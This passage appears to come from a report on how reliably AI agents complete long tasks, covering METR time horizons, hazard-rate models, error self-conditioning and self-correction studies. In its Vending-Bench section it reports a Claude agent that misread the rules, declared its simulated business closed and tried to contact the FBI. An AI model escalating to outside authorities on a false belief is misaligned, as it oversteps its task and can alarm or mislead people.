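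In its March note, METR names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, so METR tested the effect of removing them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The main cause was a handful of RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop simply showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.

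Running the same tasks with different software also changes the result. When METR switched to a new evaluation system, it tested several models on both systems with the original tasks. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164 on the new system, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Both changes were well within the confidence intervals.

METR has never claimed that its estimates for single models are very precise. Its first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The January note says "I really have no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. But according to the note, there is still little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead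 of the last one.

The note's main defence of the chart is that the trend covers a wide range of horizons. The line now extends to many hours, so its slope would be about the same whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. An error that doubled every model's horizon would not change the doubling time.

Adding more long tasks would narrow the intervals, but Cotra doubts that human time will remain a good measure of difficulty for very long ones. Debugging one failing test is a single piece of work, because each action depends on everything before it. A project that would take one person a month can usually be split among several people working at once, and a project of several years nearly always can. If agents could divide work as well as people do, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects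 this to work only partly, since planning a six-month project precisely enough to hand out in pieces might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring very long tasks by how long a large team would need to finish them.

### Guessed and noisy human times

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated how long the other 26 would take. The March note compared such estimates with real timings where both existed, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single human attempts were little better, with 80% within a factor of three.

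Errors of that size probably make the strongest agents' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest estimates include some that METR has overestimated. METR tried two corrections. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. For the second correction, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

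Another choice makes the horizons too short. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, reasoning that the failures often had nothing to do with the task's length. But if someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, that is some evidence that it takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

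ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which made the models' confidence intervals 14% wider. If METR's timings were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. At the latest rate of growth, that is a little over four months of progress. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

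An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. Suppose METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is twice too long and its estimates for older models are right. The average doubling time since GPT-4 would then be about 15% longer than it appears, but the doubling time since o3 would be over 60% longer. The January note argues that such errors could hardly change the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, but it also reports a colleague's warning that METR might be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

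METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that this agreement doesn't show the trend is right, because the same errors may affect every field. The critic says that many human times in those comparisons are also guesses, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train their models hard on all of them.

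### Fitting a different curve

Because METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an agent's estimated 50% horizon can fall when the agent improves. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Those few failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours.

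METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The mistake METR corrected in March was a penalty on steep slopes in its curve fitting, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR concluded that reasonable choices generally keep the horizons inside the published intervals, which are very wide.

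Nguyen and Fithian questioned the logistic formula's more basic assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced that straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models in the data and fitted to the results. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

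The flexible curve predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's method did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. The estimates changed most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Horizons still grow under the new estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

They also estimated each model's ability without using how long tasks take humans. These estimates were based on which tasks the model passed and how hard those tasks were for other models. After being rescaled to fit the same chart, they almost matched METR's horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of models' ability at software tasks, even where it is a poor guide to the length of task they can finish.

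The January note had already acknowledged that a flexible curve would be better, but METR had too few tasks to fit many more parameters and wanted a method that was easy to understand. A larger suite eases the shortage of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than 30 hours may not continue the roughly straight line seen so far. If the line flattened again, horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability. If it steepened, a large gain in ability would barely raise them.

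METR found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis, fits four statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well. The models predict very different future growth, so past data alone can't show which curve is right.

METR's logistic curve is also a choice of convenience, not based on a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) makes this point after applying METR's method to an online collection of mathematical programming problems. It also tried a curve in which the success rate falls exponentially with the time humans need, as it would if the risk of failure were constant. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave broadly similar horizons.

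## Whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task

If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, given no failure so far, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next unit of time, under that same condition, the hazard rate. For METR's tasks, the unit is a minute or hour of human working time. Assuming a constant hazard rate is the same as assuming a constant step error rate, with minutes in place of steps.

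### A half-life for agents

Ord proposed in 2025 that each agent has a constant hazard rate. Its success rate then halves with each fixed increase in task length, just as a radioactive sample halves over a fixed time. The 50% time horizon, h, is the agent's half-life, and the success rate on a task of length t is:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Under this model, past success doesn't change the risk ahead. An agent with a two-hour half-life that has worked for ten hours without a fatal mistake still has a 50% chance of getting through the next two hours. Dividing up the work doesn't change the risk either, so a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six ten-minute tasks in a row. Ord took the model's fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

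Ord fitted exponential curves, which assume a constant hazard rate, to METR's results for six agents. The curves matched the results about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two, though Ord ran no formal test. The match was worse for people. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

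Ord suggested two reasons: people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or the results may mix people of different ability. Even if each person has a constant hazard rate, the stronger people account for most of the successes on long tasks, which keeps the average success rate up. In a footnote, Ord added that mixing easy and hard tasks could affect the agents' curves in the same way.

### A falling hazard rate

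Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's idea in January by fitting METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the hazard rate to change over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, the formula is:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The shape parameter, k, determines how the risk changes over time. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. When k is above 1, the risk rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, the risk falls, so anything that survives the early period becomes less likely to fail. If k is 0.6, the hazard rate drops by 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

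Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model and for people. For the leading models, k was between 0.6 and 0.9, and for people it was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 | Success if k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 63% | 58% |
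| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k therefore means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. Hamilton's explanation was that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models continue to fail at random more often.

Ord accepted the result within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been convincing, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

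Newer models had lower hazard rates at every point, but Hamilton saw no sign that k changed with a model's size. Differences in k between models may be mostly noise. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR compared about ten ways of fitting its data. The one that best predicted results on unseen task families gave every model the same slope.

### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

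Hamilton could not tell whether the Weibull curve or METR's logistic curve was better. Each fitted seven of the models best. The two curves are nearly the same at success rates between 20% and 80%, but they differ greatly at very high success rates.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 and a logistic curve with a slope of 0.84 fall from 80% to 20% success over almost the same range of task lengths. They predict success rates of 74% and 76% on three-hour tasks, which METR could not tell apart with its current number of tasks. On seven-minute tasks, they predict failure rates of about 4% and 2%. The 99% horizon is 37 seconds on the Weibull curve and three minutes on the logistic curve.

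The difference between the two horizons grows because the failure rate falls more slowly on the Weibull curve as tasks get shorter. To cut the failure rate tenfold, tasks have to be about 46 times shorter on this Weibull curve but only 16 times shorter on the logistic one, so each additional nine of reliability roughly triples the gap.

In this example, the 99% horizons differ by a factor of five. Hamilton fitted the two curves to the data separately, so they don't match as closely, and Ord says the 99% horizons in the actual fits differ by a factor of 20. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but considers any 99% horizon deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

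### Testing the half-life with the 80% horizon

The 80% horizon is easier to check. If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. If k is 0.6, it should be 6.6 times as long.

METR's first paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Given the uncertainty, that is close enough to the 3.1 that Ord's model predicts for his model to have been reasonable in early 2025. Later AI models fit it less well. A METR researcher, commenting on Jonas Moss's analysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, apparently for Claude Opus 4.5. That model's 50% horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes, a ratio of 7.6. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a ratio of roughly ten.

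Some of this gap arises because failures on very easy tasks distort METR's fitted curve. But even when METR counted all the easy tasks as passed, the ratio for Opus 4.6 was about 4.5, still above 3.1.

METR's results therefore don't fit a single constant hazard rate for each agent. But they show only whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so researchers have to check the individual steps of a run to find out whether risk falls during it.

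### Accuracy falls inside a run

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gives the model a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The researchers tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69.

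Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the new number correctly to its own previous total, so that one wrong total would not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn. Mittal also found that accuracy fell during long runs, but some of that fall may be the same mistake counted repeatedly, because the paper describes errors that carry over into later steps.

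The models might have done worse because the context was getting longer or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The context stayed about the same length, so only the share of errors changed.

Both explanations were partly right. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in those answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, because a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Razied had predicted much the same thing from an argument about chess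 games.

Larger models handled long tasks much better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their record contained no errors, but they still got worse as errors were added. Prompting models to reason step by step did not stop this decline, and asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The training may have shifted their output from likely continuations toward correct answers. Or the earlier turns may have had less influence because the setup removed the models' reasoning from them. Deleting earlier turns also helped the ordinary models, which gives the second explanation some support.

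Reasoning also let models add up many more numbers in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 9,800 additions.

Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and the researchers gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. But they also report self-conditioning in agents on GAIA, a simulated shopping site and a text-based household game.

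### Longer tasks without long contexts

Making an agent forget its earlier steps may not help it on long tasks. When Mittal gave models the same number of operations with a shortened history, their success fell faster as tasks got longer. Putting all the operations into a single prompt lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same. Mittal concluded that the number of steps caused the decline, not the length of the context.

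This appears to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that deleting history helped. Mittal suggests that the shortened history left out earlier reasoning the models still needed, which may explain the difference. Removing old mistakes should help only if the agent keeps the information it needs to continue.

Zhao tested more directly whether longer tasks make the same steps harder, and found that they do. The models received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, they multiplied the last value by a coefficient from one list and added a coefficient from the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 32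 percentage points when the task continued to 96.

The longer lists in the prompt were the largest single cause for both models. For Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens, far less than the context lengths at which researchers usually look for problems. They also led the model to write 42% more, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finding entries in longer lists from the effect of reasoning for longer.

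Research on batches of separate problems supports the same conclusion. Zhao cites two 2026 papers. One found that the number of problems in a batch matters more than the length of the context. The other found that models get less accurate at each subtask when several are combined, and suggests that they reason less about each one. That can't be the whole explanation in Zhao's experiment, because Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer chains.

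The risk also rose during the runs. For Qwen3-8B, success over 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than the first 24 steps would predict if the hazard rate were constant. The shortfall for gpt-oss-20b was 13 points over 96 steps. Both models were reasoning, so the protection that Sinha and colleagues found reasoning gives between turns does not keep the risk constant within one long response.

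### Running a vending machine for months

Agents also go wrong over long periods in tasks closer to real work. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. A second agent stands in for a person who restocks the machine. Each job is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and often covers months of simulated time. The score is the value of the agent's cash and unsold stock at the end.

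Each model had five runs. One person also did the task, for five hours.

| | Average final value | Worst run | Average point when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% of the way through |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person by a wide margin on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing and lost money. All five runs had the same task, so task difficulty cannot explain the variation in results. Runs that went badly rarely recovered.

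In the shortest Sonnet run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent thought its orders had arrived before they had, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also misread the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. It declared the business closed, found it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to contact the FBI. In the best run, the agent kept track of stock and daily sales throughout and noticed that it sold more at weekends.

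The scaffold capped the model's context at the most recent 30,000 tokens of history. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the point when the context reached that cap. A false belief that each new message repeats and builds on, much like self-conditioning, would fit the pattern better. But they did not inject errors as Sinha and colleagues did, so the runs can't prove this was the cause. External notes did not necessarily help, as Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never read them back.

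These models are now old. Newer versions of the test include a full simulated year and several competing agents, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark that extends the idea to several sites. *AutoVend* also notes that it is hard to tell from a final score why an agent succeeded or failed.

### Why a falling average can hide a rising risk

Hamilton found that the risk of failure falls as tasks get longer, while Sinha and colleagues found that it rises during a run. Both can be true because METR's curves average over many different tasks. Agents tend to fail hard tasks early, so the tasks they are still getting right after several hours are mostly easy ones.

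Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant rate of 1.0 per hour. The agent completes 90% of the easier one-hour tasks and 37% of the harder ones, or 64% overall. On four-hour tasks, it completes 67% of the easier ones and 2% of the harder ones, or 34% overall. Assuming a single constant hazard rate for all tasks would instead predict 16%, which is the one-hour success rate raised to the fourth power.

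Among runs that have not yet failed, the average hazard rate drops from 0.55 per hour at the start to 0.36 after one hour and 0.12 after four. The average falls because most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed, not because any individual task becomes safer.

The average hazard rate can fall even if every task gets riskier as it goes on. Suppose each task in this example has the same success rate at one hour as before, but its hazard rate rises by about a third between the first hour and the fourth. The agent then completes 30% of its four-hour tasks, almost twice the 16% prediction, so a Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard rate.

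METR's tasks clearly vary in difficulty, even when they take people the same time. Moss estimated how hard each task was for models and found that many were about as hard as typical tasks that take people 22 times as long. For what was probably Opus 4.5, the estimated 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but only about five minutes for tasks picked at random. METR's researchers disputed the second figure, partly because Moss treated errors in METR's guesses at human times as real differences in difficulty.

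Zhao proved that METR's type of curve can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. If the slope is below 1, as it is for most recent models, the same curve could come from tasks whose hazard rates fall, stay constant or rise, depending only on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not show which of these is happening.

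### What repeated attempts reveal

Running the same task several times can help show whether the risk of failure stays constant. If the hazard rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and so does requiring two separate runs to succeed. An agent should therefore complete a two-hour task about as often as it completes a one-hour task twice in a row, provided longer tasks are no harder per hour.

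METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough test of whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it completed half of its attempts in the mixed group, two attempts at the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time. With a constant hazard rate on each task, GPT-5 would therefore succeed about 42% of the time on tasks twice as long. If all the tasks were equally hard, the figure would be 25%.

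The slope that Zhao estimated for GPT-5 gives a success rate of about 32% at twice the horizon. That is higher than 25%, as it should be if tasks vary in difficulty, but lower than 42%, which suggests that risk grows faster than task length on individual tasks. This is only a rough calculation. *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, counts 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's original suite, so each third contains only a few tasks.

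Zhao applied a more careful version of this test to all of METR's public results and found no clear evidence in any of the main analyses that risk falls during a task. On the original suite, the five strongest models all showed signs of rising risk. On the newer suite, nine out of ten models did, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao also reports that an anonymous paper under review independently reached a similar conclusion.

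Even repeated runs can't show why longer tasks are riskier. The risk might rise as the agent works, or longer tasks might be harder from the first step, as they were in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. METR's data are consistent with both explanations.

### Whether a fresh agent starts at higher risk

If the risk of failure really fell as an agent worked, replacing the agent partway through would be a mistake. An agent with an eight-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 would complete 35% of 16-hour tasks by itself. Two fresh agents working eight hours each in turn would complete only 25%, because the second would go through the risky early period again.

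This doesn't follow if the decline comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. In the earlier example, one agent completes 34% of four-hour tasks. If four fresh agents each do one hour of the same task, they also complete 34%, because the task is equally hard for all of them. The 16% figure would apply only to four unrelated one-hour tasks. And if the risk rises by a third over the four hours, the fresh agents do better, completing 34% of tasks against 30% for a single agent.

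Zhao found that a fresh start did help in the arithmetic task. When Qwen3-8B received the correct value after step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate was between 1.4% and 4.6% for each group of six steps. That was about the same as on the first 24 steps of a short task. In a related experiment, it failed 13.4% of the time on steps 19 to 24 when the task continued to step 48.

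Real projects are harder to hand over. Zhao gave the model a value known to be correct, while an agent taking over a half-finished program might inherit a hidden bug, misunderstand the goal or lack information its predecessor had learned. For such work, the early period could really be the riskiest. Zhao suggests that benchmarks could test this by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and by using the same opening steps in short and long versions of a task.

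## When checking and redoing its own work helps a model

The formula pⁿ applies only if mistakes are never corrected. In practice, the scaffold can often have the model review or test a step and redo anything that looks wrong. But a checker can also flag correct work, which the model may then replace with a mistake, so checking helps only if it removes more errors than it adds.

### The repair formula

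Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets 50 (5%) of them wrong. A checker flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones. The agent redoes every flagged step and gets 95% of them right.

The checker catches 40 of the 50 wrong steps but also flags 95 of the 950 right ones. The model redoes these 135 steps and gets about seven wrong. With the ten wrong steps that the checker missed, that leaves about 17 errors instead of 50.

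In general, let e be the error rate, d the share of wrong steps that the checker catches, f the share of right steps that it flags by mistake, and r the chance that a redone step is right. After one round of checking:

new error rate = e(1 − d) + (e·d + (1 − e)·f)(1 − r)

The first term is the errors that the checker missed. The second is the flagged steps that the model got wrong when it redid them. Subtracting the new error rate from e shows that the round helps if:

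e·d·r > (1 − e)·f·(1 − r)

The left side is the wrong steps the model fixes, and the right side is the correct steps it makes wrong. Each case in the table starts from a 5% error rate.

| | Wrong steps caught (d) | Right steps flagged (f) | Redone steps right (r) | New error rate | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | – | – | 5% | 8% |
| Good checker, good repairs | 80% | 10% | 95% | 1.7% | 43% |
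| Poor checker, poor repairs | 50% | 10% | 50% | 8.5% | 1% |
| Poor checker with no false alarms | 50% | 0% | 50% | 3.8% | 15% |

The last two rows differ only in false alarms. A checker that misses half the errors is still useful if it doesn't flag correct work as wrong.

False alarms matter more as the agent gets better, because there is more correct work to spoil. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same condition with two rates that are easier to measure. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, which is d·r in the formula above. The corruption rate is the share of right answers that become wrong, or f(1 − r). The agent breaks even when the correction rate equals the corruption rate times the number of right answers per wrong answer. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. An agent with 95% accuracy that spoils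 more than one in 19 of its right answers ends up worse off even if it fixes every error.

If the agent repeats the check and the two rates stay the same, its accuracy approaches the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of this kind in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, in which the gap between accuracy and its final level shrinks by the same factor each round. The good checker in the table would eventually bring accuracy to 99.3%, while the poor one with false alarms would lower it from 95% to 83%.

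But real rates don't stay the same. A test that misses an error once will miss it every time. In the first example, if the test misses the same ten errors every round, the error rate can't fall below 1%. Steps the model got wrong are also likely to be harder than average, so r should be lower for them than for steps it got right.

### The first self-correction loops

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction loops popular. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, without outside information. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed at a task writes down what went wrong, and the scaffold includes those notes in the next attempt.

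Self-Refine's large published gains were mostly on tasks that people or models judge by preference. According to results reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), GPT-4's score for writing dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its score for making code run faster rose only from 27.3 to 36.0.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer questions with definite answers, review their answers, and then answer again with the review in the prompt. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The researchers suspected that asking the model to reconsider pushed it towards wrong options, which often looked relevant. Rewording the request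 didn't solve the problem.

GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% in the same experiment when the scaffold stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. The model never had a chance to change a correct answer, so the corruption rate was zero. Huang and colleagues pointed out that some earlier successes, including Reflexion's on general-knowledge questions, had relied on answer keys in this way. This setup isn't useful in practice, because people who already have the answers don't need a model to find them.

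Reitich used these totals to calculate that GPT-4 must have spoiled between eight and 17 correct answers in one unaided round, depending on how many wrong ones it fixed. It started with 191 correct answers and nine wrong ones, and had 183 correct after the round. With the answer key, it fixed four of the nine. Fixing all nine would have made up for at most nine spoiled answers.

Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from revision came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task with required content, Self-Refine had reported an improvement from 44% to 67%, but its review prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

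*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction did work when reliable outside feedback was available, when developers had trained the model for it on a large scale, or when a task was unusually easy to check, for example because the answer could be split into parts. The main obstacle was producing good feedback. Reflexion partly met the condition of reliable outside feedback, because on games and programming tasks its feedback came from the game or from running the code.

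### Training a model to correct itself

Later that year, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to revise its own answers (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They first tested a model without this training. They gave 500 mathematics problems to Gemini 1.5 Flash, told it after each answer that there might be an error, and asked it to correct any it found. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it corrected its answers to 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

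Training the model on examples of successful corrections made the problem slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 41.2% after revision, because the model had learned to make changes without learning when to make them. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same nearly stopped the damage, but the model then fixed only 2.6% of problems. In another version, the model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

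Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own mistakes. The first stage rewarded correct second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewarded both answers and added a bonus for improvement between them. Without such measures, the model tends to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. Revision raised the trained model's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, correcting wrong answers on 5.8% of problems and replacing right answers with wrong ones on 1.4%.

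Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The share of correct answers that the model made wrong fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers that it fixed rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

Even those rates would make a very accurate agent less accurate. If they applied to steps with 95% accuracy, one round of revision would raise the error rate from 5% to 6.5%. The gains also levelled off after two attempts.

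### Self-review in newer models

Whether a newer model benefits from reviewing its own work depends heavily on how easy the answer is to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers without outside feedback. One test asked for true-or-false values that would make a long logical formula true. Such values are hard to find, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Here, the review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all the problems.

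The other tests included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On these tests, the models changed correct answers to wrong ones in up to 13.25% of all problems. Across the roughly 23 kinds of task in BBEH, revision tended to help more on those that other models had rated easier to check.

The table shows correction and corruption rates calculated from some of the results from Stav and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues. The last column is the starting accuracy above which revision would lower accuracy if the rates stayed the same.

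| Task and model | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6% to 41.4% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Mathematics, after SCoRe training | 60.0% to 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% to 23.5% | 19% | 52% | 26% |
| BBEH open questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% to 43.4% | 24% | 25% | 49% |
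| BBEH open questions, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% to 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Logical formulas, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% to 82.9% | 57% | 0.7% | 99% |

When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite revised its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, it changed half of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose seven points because so few of its original answers were correct. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the gain may have come from guessing again. On BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro fixed a smaller share of its errors than Flash Lite did, but it hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

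To finish hundreds of steps, an agent needs a step accuracy well above 99%, which is higher than any break-even point in the table. Self-review wouldn't necessarily harm such an agent, because the rates might be better on easy steps than on hard exam questions. But a gain on a hard exam is weak evidence that an agent should review every step.

Strong models may also have fewer errors left that they can fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposed that stronger models make deeper mistakes. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models' gains may also be small because these models already correct themselves while reasoning.

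### Why models overlook their own mistakes

A model sometimes has the knowledge to correct a mistake but doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 models without reasoning training reached the right answer about a third as often when the error was in their own answer as when it was in the user's message. Some of the errors were as simple as a wrong answer to 1 + 1.

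Tsui traced this to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the planted error closed 89% of the gap, and brief training on 5,306 examples of corrections closed 76%.

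*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found a similar effect in agents. An agent rejected a wrong claim from its private reasoning more often when the scaffold presented the same words as coming from outside. Telling the agent to distrust itself did not have this effect. The agent had often worked out the right answer anyway, without pointing out the mistake.

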